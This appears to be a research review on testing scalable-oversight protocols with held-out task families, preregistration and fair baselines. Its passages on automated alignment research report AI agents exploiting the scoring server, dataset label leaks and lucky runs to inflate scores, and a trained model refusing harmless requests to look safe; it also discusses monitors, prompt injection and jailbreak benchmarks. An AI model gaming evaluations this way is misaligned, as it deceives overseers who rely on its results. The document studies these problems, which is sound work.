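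Changing the subject matter often did little harm. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge answers to Python programming problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. But when the same model was trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the model had learned features that usually accompany instruction-following rather than learning to recognize instruction-following itself. History questions could not reveal this because the same features also accompanied the right answers there. A held-out family is informative only if the protocol's shortcut fails on it, and designers may not know what that shortcut is.

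The team then collected 15 difficult shifts into a benchmark. The team's best method still scored near or below chance on six of them. It did better than standard fine-tuning overall, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the team had selected shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly, so standard fine-tuning would look worse than on a fair sample.

The underlying problem remains. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey that covers reward models but does not build on GENIES, reports that most of them are designed for narrow domains and often generalize poorly across tasks.

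### Leaving one family out

A team with only a few task families may not want to reserve any of them permanently for testing. Leave-one-family-out testing lets it use every family for both development and testing. With six families, the team develops the protocol on five, freezes it and tests it on the sixth. It then starts again with a different family left out, until it has tested on each family once.

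The six rounds may produce six slightly different protocols, so they measure how well this way of developing protocols works on a family not used in development. If the team then develops a final protocol on all six families, that version has no held-out test of its own.

Each round has to begin from scratch. This is easy when a program picks the prompt and word limit from a fixed menu by a fixed rule, but close to impossible when people design the protocol by hand, because someone who saw it fail on contracts last week can't forget that while developing a version with contracts held out.

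The left-out family must also play no part in choosing the version to test, because even a choice between two variants makes it a development family. Suppose the team has two ordinary variants and reports whichever does better on the left-out family. In the worked model, that variant looks 3 points better than average, but only 0.4 of a point would carry over to another family.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured the effect of breaking this rule in image classification. Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. A method learns from every domain but one and is scored on the domain left out. For each method, the researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings and compared three ways of choosing among them:

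- accuracy on spare images from the training domains
- accuracy on each training domain in turn, when the model has learned from the other training domains
- accuracy on images from the test domain itself, which they call the "oracle" and do not accept as a valid way to run a benchmark

The oracle raised accuracy by about two points on average, but by much more on Coloured MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. A method called invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% there when the researchers chose its settings with spare training images, and 70.2% when they used the test domain. They tried the same number of settings both times. Anyone who saw only the higher score would have credited the method with a gain that came from choosing settings on the test domain.

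None of the eight specialized methods beat plain training on the pooled data by more than one point on average under any of the three selection rules, even though the field was publishing several new algorithms a year. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some earlier papers hadn't explained how they chose their settings, so those papers may have used the test data to choose them.

Leaving out one training domain at a time was a poor way to choose settings. Plain training averaged 63.8% with settings chosen this way and 67.0% with settings chosen on images set aside from the training data, although most of that difference comes from Coloured MNIST. Leaving out domains may therefore be better for testing a protocol than for choosing one.

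They also argue that a method is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing its settings. For debate, that would mean publishing both the word limit that worked on mathematics and a rule for setting the limit on an unfamiliar kind of task.

DomainBed's procedure is now standard. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for example, bars data from the test domain from training, validation, tuning and model selection. The results remain disappointing. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods that combine signals such as video and sound, giving each the same tuning budget, and concluded that the specialized methods offer only marginal gains over plain training.

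The ranking of the methods changed with the task family. MBCD was the best of the nine at recognizing actions in kitchen videos with sound, at 64.9% against 59.8% for plain training, but the worst at diagnosing faults in motors, at 69.1% against 69.9%. Another method, MOOSA, beat plain training by 8.3 points on motors and by 1.0 on judging sentiment. Dong and colleagues retuned every method for every dataset, so settings left over from another task can't explain these differences. The methods suited some families better than others, much as in the worked model.

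A domain can also be new to the method but familiar to the underlying model. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined methods that start from CLIP, a type of model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. They sorted DomainBed's test images by how well the starting model already matched each image to its correct label. Recent methods did very well where the match was good, but every method struggled where it was poor. A poor match may also mean that an image is hard or unusual, so this isn't a pure measure of what the model has seen before. The same problem arises in oversight experiments, where a team may never have used contract law to develop its protocol, while its debater and judge models have read a great deal of it in training.

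### What became of the Atari test games

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, met these problems earlier. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) use "evaluation overfitting" to describe cases where an algorithm does well in an evaluation but not across the conditions the evaluation is meant to represent. They worried mainly that designers would fit the learning algorithm itself to a benchmark. In the extreme case, someone could enter a program for Mountain Car, a standard test problem, with the best solution already built in, and it would beat every program that had to learn. A milder version can happen without dishonesty, because designers pick up knowledge of a benchmark by working with it.

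Overfitting differs from fitting, which means specializing in the tasks a method is intended for, at the expense of other tasks. Fitting is desirable. A debate protocol intended only for contract review doesn't have to work on mathematics, so its designers need to state its intended tasks before anyone can judge whether it is overfitted.

Whiteson and colleagues' remedy was to define a distribution of environments and draw separate samples from it for tuning and testing. To demonstrate this, they made many variations on three standard problems by adding noise and distorting what the agent observes. They tuned three types of agent on 25 environments, trying 3,024 configurations of each type, and tested the best configurations on 100 new environments. An agent that worked out the scale of its observations did much better than one with a fixed scale, and about as well as one that received the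 right scale in advance. On a single benchmark, the designer could have looked up the scale, so the ability to adapt would have shown no advantage. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the demonstration to favour the adaptive agent. The test environments were also variations on the tuning problems, so they differed fairly little from the environments used for tuning.

They also point out that averaging scores from different tasks can mislead when the scores are on different scales, just as averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures would. They suggest counting how often one method beats another instead. When they pooled all three problems, the agent with the best average score did significantly worse on this count than the agent chosen by pairwise wins. The problem of scale applies directly to tests on several task families, since five points of accuracy on two-choice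 story questions are not obviously the same amount of progress as five points on open-ended programming.

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tested their methods on Atari 2600 video games that other people had designed. They tuned the methods on five games, then drew 50 test games at random from 123 that met stated conditions. They wrote that a team would ideally run its methods on the test games only once and make no changes afterwards.

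An agent still learned each test game from scratch through 5,000 rounds of practice, but the method stayed fixed, including its learning rate and the way it encoded the screen. A frozen oversight protocol could similarly let a judge practise on a new family before the test, as long as the designers didn't change the protocol in response.

The split revealed that DISCO, a method that tried to identify objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the training games but much worse on the unseen ones. On the training game Asterix, it scored 755, against 860 for BASS, a method based on screen colours. On the test game Zaxxon, it scored 70, against 2,069 for BASS. These are only two games, but Bellemare and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the full results.

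Later researchers often ignored the split between training and test games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that some had chosen their settings using the entire suite of games, and that a few had tuned for each game separately. The paper called for a return to the split.

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tuning to particular environments and testing on selected subsets of problems as prominent once again, and credits Whiteson's group with an early warning. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) raises the possibility that researchers over-tuned two well-known agents, Rainbow and DER, each to a different version of the Atari benchmark. One version allows far more training than the other, so a method can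 be fitted even to the amount of training allowed.

Researchers still use held-out games to test networks pre-trained on many games. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups games by their distance from the training set: 50 games for pre-training, ten unseen games from the same genres, and five with entirely new mechanics. Oversight researchers could easily copy this design, which shows both whether a method generalizes and how far.

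*MHWA* (2026) uses five unseen games and reports that the benefit of earlier training was uneven. For example, its system was competitive on Pong but weaker on Robotank. The developers of an earlier system, JOWA, had used the same five games. This makes the two systems easy to compare, but it also means that MHWA's developers could look up JOWA's results on every test game before they began.

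## What happened when methods were fixed and then tried on unseen datasets?

Weak-to-strong supervision has been tested with something close to the Atari split. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents developed training methods on chat data. The team then fixed two of the methods and tried them on mathematics and coding. One worked on both, though only half as well on coding. The other worked on mathematics but hurt performance on coding.

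### Nine agents and a chat dataset

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The team built three datasets for them. In the chat dataset, a model picks the better of two replies. In the mathematics and coding datasets, it decides whether a solution is correct.

Each dataset has an in-distribution test set that resembles the training data and an out-of-distribution test set that differs from it. For chat, the out-of-distribution questions come from other public collections. For mathematics, they come from AIME, a hard American school competition, and for coding, they are the harder problems in the same collection.

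Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem for five days, or 800 hours in total. Each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents could run experiments, read each other's findings and code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, and the search cost about $18,000.

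Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable each of the weak model's labels is, combines this with the strong model's existing prediction, and trains the strong model on the resulting probabilities. It then repeats the estimate with the improved model.

The 0.97 is a development score, because the agents could ask for a PGR as often as they liked, on both sets of test questions, and keep whatever raised it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into "a validation set with an OOD split" (OOD means out-of-distribution). Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. At looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits appeared. The jump from 0.23 to 0.97 is good evidence that agents can search quickly, but the team needed other datasets to learn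 whether the methods worked elsewhere.

### Two methods on mathematics and coding

The team applied two of the chat methods to mathematics and coding. It allowed itself to retune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, but not to add, remove or change any component. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, gives these PGRs:

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
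|---|---|---|
| Best method on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Other method | 0.75 | made matters worse |

The best method scored nearly as high on mathematics as it had on chat. On coding, it still scored about twice as high as the best human-tuned method, but its lead was roughly 0.24, down from 0.74 on chat.

According to Wen and colleagues, the other method failed on coding because it relies heavily on the answers the strong model gives before any training, and those answers were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

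A trial on Anthropic's production system had similar problems. The team used the label-correcting method described above to train Claude Sonnet 4 on a different set of chat preferences. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This method also depends on the strong model's judgments before training, and here its preferences between replies were too slight to correct the weak labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences too crudely, because they had the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

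Both failures suggest that methods of this type need a strong model whose untrained answers are already informative. Before applying such a method to a new task, a team without correct labels could measure how strong the model's preferences are, but not how accurate they are.

The production trial is weak evidence about the search as a whole. It changed the model, the data and the training system together, so we can't tell which change mattered. Anthropic also describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78 on chat, so the best method has apparently not had a production trial.

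### Exploits that passed the out-of-distribution test

The most useful finding for designing held-out tests was how the agents cheated. They found patterns in the datasets that gave away the right labels, extracted information from the scoring server, kept lucky runs, and, on the coding task, got answers without relying on either model. None of the researchers had predicted this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

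In both mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also scored well on out-of-distribution questions. Such questions are a standard way to expose shortcuts of this kind, but they did not expose them here.

The likely reason is that the team changed the questions but built the dataset the same way. Suppose a team's method of collecting solutions means that correct ones tend to be longer than wrong ones. If the team uses the same method for harder problems, length will still indicate which solutions are correct. Clymer and colleagues' reward models had passed the test on history questions for much the same reason.

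Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent this. In the coding data, for example, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone could not predict the label. They now recommend that agents develop methods on several domains and datasets at once, and that researchers test the resulting methods on entirely new datasets. A new dataset from a different source is more likely to lack the pattern that a shortcut depends on.

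### How strict was the test on mathematics and coding?

The team kept the components of both methods fixed, which is the central requirement of a strict test, but left itself a good deal of freedom in other choices.

The same team built all three datasets, and all three ask for a choice between two options. The subject changed between development and test, but the format and the source of the supervisor's weakness stayed the same. Any quirk in how the team builds datasets could also affect all three. The results therefore show that a method developed on one of the team's datasets can work on two others, but they don't show that it would work on datasets built by someone else.

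Agents in the project had also already worked on the mathematics and coding datasets, and had found ways to score well on them without learning anything from the weak model. The team reserved these datasets for testing for that reason, and used chat for development because it was harder to exploit.

This history makes selection bias less likely, because the team evidently didn't choose mathematics and coding after seeing the chat methods do well there. But it also makes a high score harder to interpret. If a dataset contains cues that reveal its labels, a student may learn to use them during training, even when nobody designed the method to look for them. This could explain some of the 0.94 on mathematics.

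The team also had to choose two methods from the many that the agents produced. Wen and colleagues call the two "representative", while Anthropic calls them the two highest-performing. If the team took the top two by chat score, the choice could not have favoured methods that happen to transfer well. If it used its own judgment, or tried other methods first, the reported scores are probably too high. Either way, two methods on two datasets are too few to estimate how often such methods transfer, especially as the four results aren't independent.

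Retuning the hyperparameters may matter more than it seems. It is like setting a new word limit for each subject in a debate protocol. If the team used correct labels from the new datasets to choose the settings, then the method got 0.94 and 0.47 using information that a real supervisor would not have. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, choosing settings on the test domain raised one method's accuracy on one dataset by 18 points.

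Finally, without a threshold set in advance, people can call the coding result good or bad. Its PGR of 0.47 is double what the human-tuned methods achieved but half of what the same method achieved on chat. To the team's credit, it reported the harmful result on coding and the null result in production, both of which it could have left out to make the work look better.

### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

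In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed the advice to develop methods on several datasets. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, one kind at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing).

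For each failure, the agents worked to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how far a method raised the score from the untrained model's level toward a perfect score, as a fraction of that gap. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

The controls were tighter than in April. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which the system then froze. A monitoring model checked the code against the paper. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they never handled the test questions. The researchers also kept one more benchmark per failure in files the agents had no permission to read.

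The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), and 39% to 82% for the other eight failures. These are again development scores, and nine of the ten are the best of more than 150 attempts.

On the held-out benchmarks, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers chose the top method without using the held-out scores, so the test is clean, but beating an untrained model is a modest standard. The benchmarks also differ in how far they are from the development data. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark used a new format in which the model uses tools. For power seeking and privacy, each held-out benchmark was an unseen part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing, and the April exploits had passed a split of roughly that kind.

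The test on larger models is less clean because the researchers used the same held-out benchmark to pick the methods and to measure the improvement. For each failure, they took the leading methods, picked the one with the best held-out score, and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, often from a different developer. The improvement persisted in all ten cases. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is well below frontier scale.

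Better evidence comes from Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. A judge model then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. In the main experiment, the researchers did not use these audits to select anything. The agents' methods did better than the untrained model for "almost every" failure and conversation length.

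For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the ranking:

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gap closed by the winning method | 82% | 79% |
| Audit score, untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Audit score, method from the middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Audit score, winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The two fixes had similar benchmark results but different audit results. The fix for prompt injection carried over almost completely, while the fix for deception closed less than a third of the gap to a perfect audit score. On deception, the winning method did no better in the audit than a middling one, so the later part of the search may have produced gains specific to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to be sure.

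### One benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues ran a side experiment that bears most directly on how to develop an oversight protocol. They had a team of agents optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of the usual set. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where it made the model worse.

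They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers ran each team's winning method on the tests it had not optimized, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

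In the earlier worked model, a protocol tuned on one family likewise kept little of its advantage on a new one. The real case is in some ways more striking, because the jailbreak benchmarks all measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so one might have expected them to count as a single family. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should optimize as many benchmarks as possible, but every benchmark used in development is one fewer to hold out for testing.

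### The human comparison and the side effects

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and published on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%.

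The contest was uneven because the agents revised their methods after every score, while the researchers could not revise theirs at all. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' figure is also biased upwards, since it is the highest of many noisy scores. They scored both sides on the development benchmarks, so the comparison can't show whose ideas generalize better.

Anthropic's claim that the fixes did not degrade the models' general capabilities is too strong. The researchers rejected a method only if it did significantly worse on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The rule excluded a collapse but let through losses that users might well notice. (Another version of the paper has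 the more guarded title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), without the word "reliably".)

A rule fixed in advance worked better in a separate run on a model with 32 billion parameters, where agents tackled ten failures together. The highest-scoring method closed far more of the gap than the eventual winner, with a combined score of 48 against 22. The researchers rejected it because it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. They had decided beforehand to check for this because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe.

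In the most ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is not evidence of generalization, because the agents in this trial were optimizing for the Petri score, whereas the main experiment had used Petri only as a held-out test.

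### Why fixing a measured failure is a different problem

The August study is a good model of how to organize a held-out test, but it did not test an oversight protocol. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, and they name scalable oversight as an example of the harder problems they set aside.

In their experiments, stronger models mostly supervised weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and scored the audits of models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. An oversight experiment needs a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model, and should mainly measure how often the judge is wrong. The behaviour of trained models carried over in August, but in an oversight test the accuracy of the judge's verdicts has to carry over.

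Success on measurable problems may not be enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Chen and colleagues cite on this point, argues that on research tasks that are hard to supervise, human approval does not show that the work is correct, so systematic errors can go undetected. One option is to train agents on tasks that are easier to check and rely on them to generalize. Held-out task families can partly test whether they do, but only on tasks where somebody eventually knows the right answers.

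The April study is closer to oversight, because its student learned from a weaker model. But the agents found their methods by consulting scores based on correct labels, so the research itself was not weakly supervised.

### Debaters chosen on mathematics and reused on exam questions

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a smaller test of whether a choice of debaters carries over to new questions. The debaters are copies of one model, each slightly altered by adding random noise to its weights. Four copies answer a question, read each other's answers over five rounds, and vote. The researchers chose teams of four using questions from AMC12, an American school mathematics competition, then used the same teams on 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the MMLU exam questions.

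They tried three rules for choosing a team on two base models. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Redux before and after the debate:

| Rule for choosing the team | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four most accurate copies | 72.7% → 75.3% | 56.0% → 56.7% |
| Copies that together cover the most questions, using correct answers | 75.3% → 76.7% | 54.0% → 56.3% |
| The same idea, using agreement between copies instead | 72.3% → 76.3% | 55.3% → 58.3% |

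Accuracy rose in all six cases, by 0.67 to 4 points, or two to twelve questions. In the case with the largest gain, 18 wrong answers became right and 6 right answers became wrong. That result would be fairly unlikely by chance if it were the only comparison (p is about 0.02), but it is less unlikely as the best of six. The rule with the highest final accuracy differed between the two base models.

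A comparison with teams chosen on MMLU-Redux's own training questions is more informative. With Qwen3-4B, the two coverage rules gave final accuracies of 75.7% and 75.3% when Zhao and colleagues applied them to those questions, and 76.7% and 76.3% when they applied them to AMC12's mathematics problems. Choosing the team on mathematics caused no loss of accuracy that a test of this size could detect.

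MMLU-Redux was not fully held out, because the researchers had used its training questions, along with those from other datasets, to decide how much noise to add to the copies. The study also had no weaker judge. The debaters were all about equally capable and settled the answer by majority vote, with a model used only to break ties. The result suggests that a useful mix of debaters can carry over from one subject to another, but the study did not test whether a weaker judge could tell which debater was right.

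## What should be fixed in writing before the test, and what counts as failure?

The coding result in Anthropic's April study was hard to call a success or a failure because nobody had set a passing score in advance. An oversight experiment also leaves many other choices open, from the wording of the judge's prompt to whether to drop a task family. The team could use any of these choices to make a disappointing result look better, so it should settle them in a written plan before it has any results.

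### What goes into the plan

Vaccaro's template was written for experiments with AI agents, but most of it applies directly to oversight protocols. It has researchers specify exact model versions, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4", and the exact text of every prompt, because small changes in wording or formatting can change how a model behaves. Researchers who use a model through a provider should also record the date, since the provider may alter the model without renaming it. Researchers testing debate need to record these details for the judge as well as the debaters.

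Some protocols need a small change before they can run on a new family, as when Kenton and colleagues replaced "quote" with "passage". Vaccaro allows such changes if the plan gives the rule for making them. For example, the researchers might commit to adding 500 tokens of context (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%, and to switching to harder questions from a backup set if it exceeds 90%. An oversight team would need different thresholds. A judge choosing between two answers scores 50% by guessing, so accuracy would almost never fall below 20%.

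A team can't fully describe a protocol it is still developing, so it may need to write the plan in two parts. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) suggests this for researchers who build models to forecast outcomes. Before training, the researchers record the question, test data, metric and baselines. Once the model is final, they record its details, whether they have already accessed the test data, and anything they have changed since the first record. An oversight team could record its claim and metric in the first part and the frozen protocol in the second.

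The plan should have a separate entry for the judge, stating whether it reasons step by step before answering and how the answers are ordered. Kenton and colleagues found that such reasoning tended to lower judges' accuracy or make no difference, and that judges often favoured an answer because of its position, more so in debate than in other protocols. If a protocol uses several judges, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* proposes, the plan must also specify how to combine their verdicts.

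A debate produces much more text than a judge answering alone, so differences in compute can affect the comparison. Vaccaro warns that researchers can get the result they want by giving one condition more "thinking room". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* checked for this on the programming problems by adding a second, independent consultant to the baseline, which still did worse than debate. Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so a team that tried 14 versions of its debate prompt should give the baseline prompt similar attention.

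The choice of metric can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. In earlier work on how widely social-media posts spread, Hofman and colleagues predicted with almost 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten reposts, mainly because so few posts do. When they predicted the number of reposts instead, they explained only about 35% of the variation. Similarly, a judge that approves nearly everything can look accurate if most of the answers it evaluates are right.

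The team should also state the smallest gain that would matter, which isn't the same as the gain it expects. For example, a team might expect debate to add eight points but still consider a gain of three worthwhile. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to record the performance they expect relative to the baseline and how that expectation will limit their interpretation.

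Researchers can easily forget to preregister their rules for excluding outputs. The template in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* defines an invalid output and states how to handle it. For example, researchers might rerun it once with identical settings and, if it is still invalid, drop it or fill in a value by a stated method. The template also sets a rate of invalid outputs above which they abandon the model. In an oversight test, dropping invalid outputs could favour debate, because long debates are more likely to hit a length limit. If this happens mostly on hard questions, the remaining questions will be easier.

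In the pilot history that Vaccaro asks for, researchers should also report whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts is not necessarily wrong, but the chosen prompt may have performed best partly by luck. If researchers plan to test whether a finding generalizes, they must list every variation beforehand and report every result. For an oversight team, the variations include every task family.

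Software can help enforce the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the experiment would not start unless the plan file exactly matched the committed version. One part of the experiment kept failing to run. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers wrote that they would record the result as missing if it failed again. It failed again, and they recorded it as missing.

### Which baseline does the protocol have to beat?

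In ordinary consultancy, a coin flip decides which answer the AI defends, while in open consultancy the AI chooses. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a strong model is right on 85% of questions, and the judge reaches the correct verdict 90% of the time when the model defends a right answer but only 30% of the time when it defends a wrong one.

- Ordinary consultancy: (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60%
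- Open consultancy: 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 30% = 81%

A debate protocol that brings the judge to 72% accuracy beats the first baseline by 12 points and loses to the second, open consultancy, by nine. The judge is equally gullible in both baselines, and open consultancy scores higher only because the model is usually right. A team that chooses its baseline after the test can therefore report that debate did better or worse than the baseline.

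Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (2024) that researchers should use the open version of consultancy because it is a stronger way to get answers from an untrusted expert. If true answers are generally easier to defend, training a model to be convincing will also push it towards picking true answers. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with suitable training, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

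A researcher who had worked on the debate experiments replied in the comments that if the model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything. Assigning answers at random prevents this, so it is easier to see how much useful information a protocol gives the judge. The researcher thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also picks its side. Roger accepted ordinary consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work, but thought that anyone asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative.

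Both are right about different questions, so a plan should state the claim and the baseline together. One compromise is to let the model pick its side but choose the test questions so that the model is wrong on half of them. Always agreeing with the model then scores 50%. But the questions a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than average, so the scores won't represent ordinary use.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

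Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, raise a more fundamental objection and argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare protocols. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are mostly truthful (Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90% of the time on a sample of their questions), so OpenTrust would beat any protocol with a weak judge even though it involves no oversight. Ordinary consultancy avoids this, but they agree with Kenton and colleagues that it is too easy to beat.

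They propose measuring how much better an AI does under a protocol by arguing for the truth. The experimenters run the protocol twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is:

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the AI argues for the false one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is zero, as it should be for a protocol that rewards lies as much as truth. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so the ASD is just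 another measure of the judge's accuracy.

Logarithms become infinite when a probability is zero, so in practice they prefer a version based on squared errors. It works out to 2 × (p_true − p_false), which ranges from −2 to 2. They tried it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, arguing the answers:

| Protocol | ASD | p_true − p_false, in points |
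|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |

Debate beat consultancy by at least 50 points, but beat the judge alone by only seven to nine. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think consultancy does so badly because a judge who questions the AI becomes easier to manipulate.

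The ASD is a better measure than accuracy of what a protocol would teach a model in training, but a team that wants to know whether the judge's verdicts are good enough to use still needs accuracy. The ASD also depends on models lying competently when told to. If the false arguments are weak, almost any protocol will appear to reward honesty.

### When a task family can't test the protocol

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment in which the false arguments were weak. The experiment tested whether debate could help people judge something they don't understand. The researchers recruited five people who couldn't program, showed them a short function with an input, and asked which of two outputs was correct. The judges could search the web and hear either a debate or a consultant.

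In the first pilot, which used fairly easy problems and GPT-4 Turbo, judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. The researchers then switched to harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, and the judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies.

Consultancy did well mainly because the models were bad at arguing for wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo made vague arguments, and one consultant defended a wrong output by citing the "abstract logic" of the code. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. On harder questions, the honest side also made too many mistakes. Some judges worked through the code themselves.

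The researchers dropped the project in that form, and in their postmortem they do not count it as a negative result for debate. They had included consultancy partly to check that the AI could exploit a judge's ignorance, and consultancy's accuracy of 90% to 100% suggests that it couldn't. This reasoning is sound, but the postmortem gives no threshold for how accurate consultancy could be before the setting became invalid, so nobody can be sure that the researchers would have rejected the setting if debate had scored ten out of ten.

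BMC Biology's *Registered Reports* guidelines deal with this by requiring authors to describe "outcome-neutral criteria" before collecting data. These are conditions an experiment must meet to be able to test its hypothesis, such as scores that aren't all near the top or bottom of the scale, and they have to be independent of the hypothesis itself. For an oversight protocol, the set-up checks should establish that:

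- the judge is weaker than the model it supervises
- the judge has room to improve
- wrong answers come with arguments good enough to fool the judge
- the answer key is reliable

The plan must also specify when to run each check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the supposedly stronger model began slightly below the judge on the mathematics problems and overtook it early in training. Checking only before training whether that model was stronger would have ruled out a good experiment.

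A test can end without success in three ways. The protocol failed if the data rule out a gain big enough to matter, or show harm. The result is inconclusive if the data fit both a useful gain and no gain. If a task family did not pass its set-up checks, it could not test the protocol, so its scores count neither for nor against the protocol. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* used a simpler rule that counted a hypothesis as supported if the difference was statistically significant in the predicted direction, and as "not supported" otherwise. That rule is hard to manipulate, but it does not distinguish a protocol that failed from one tested on too few questions.

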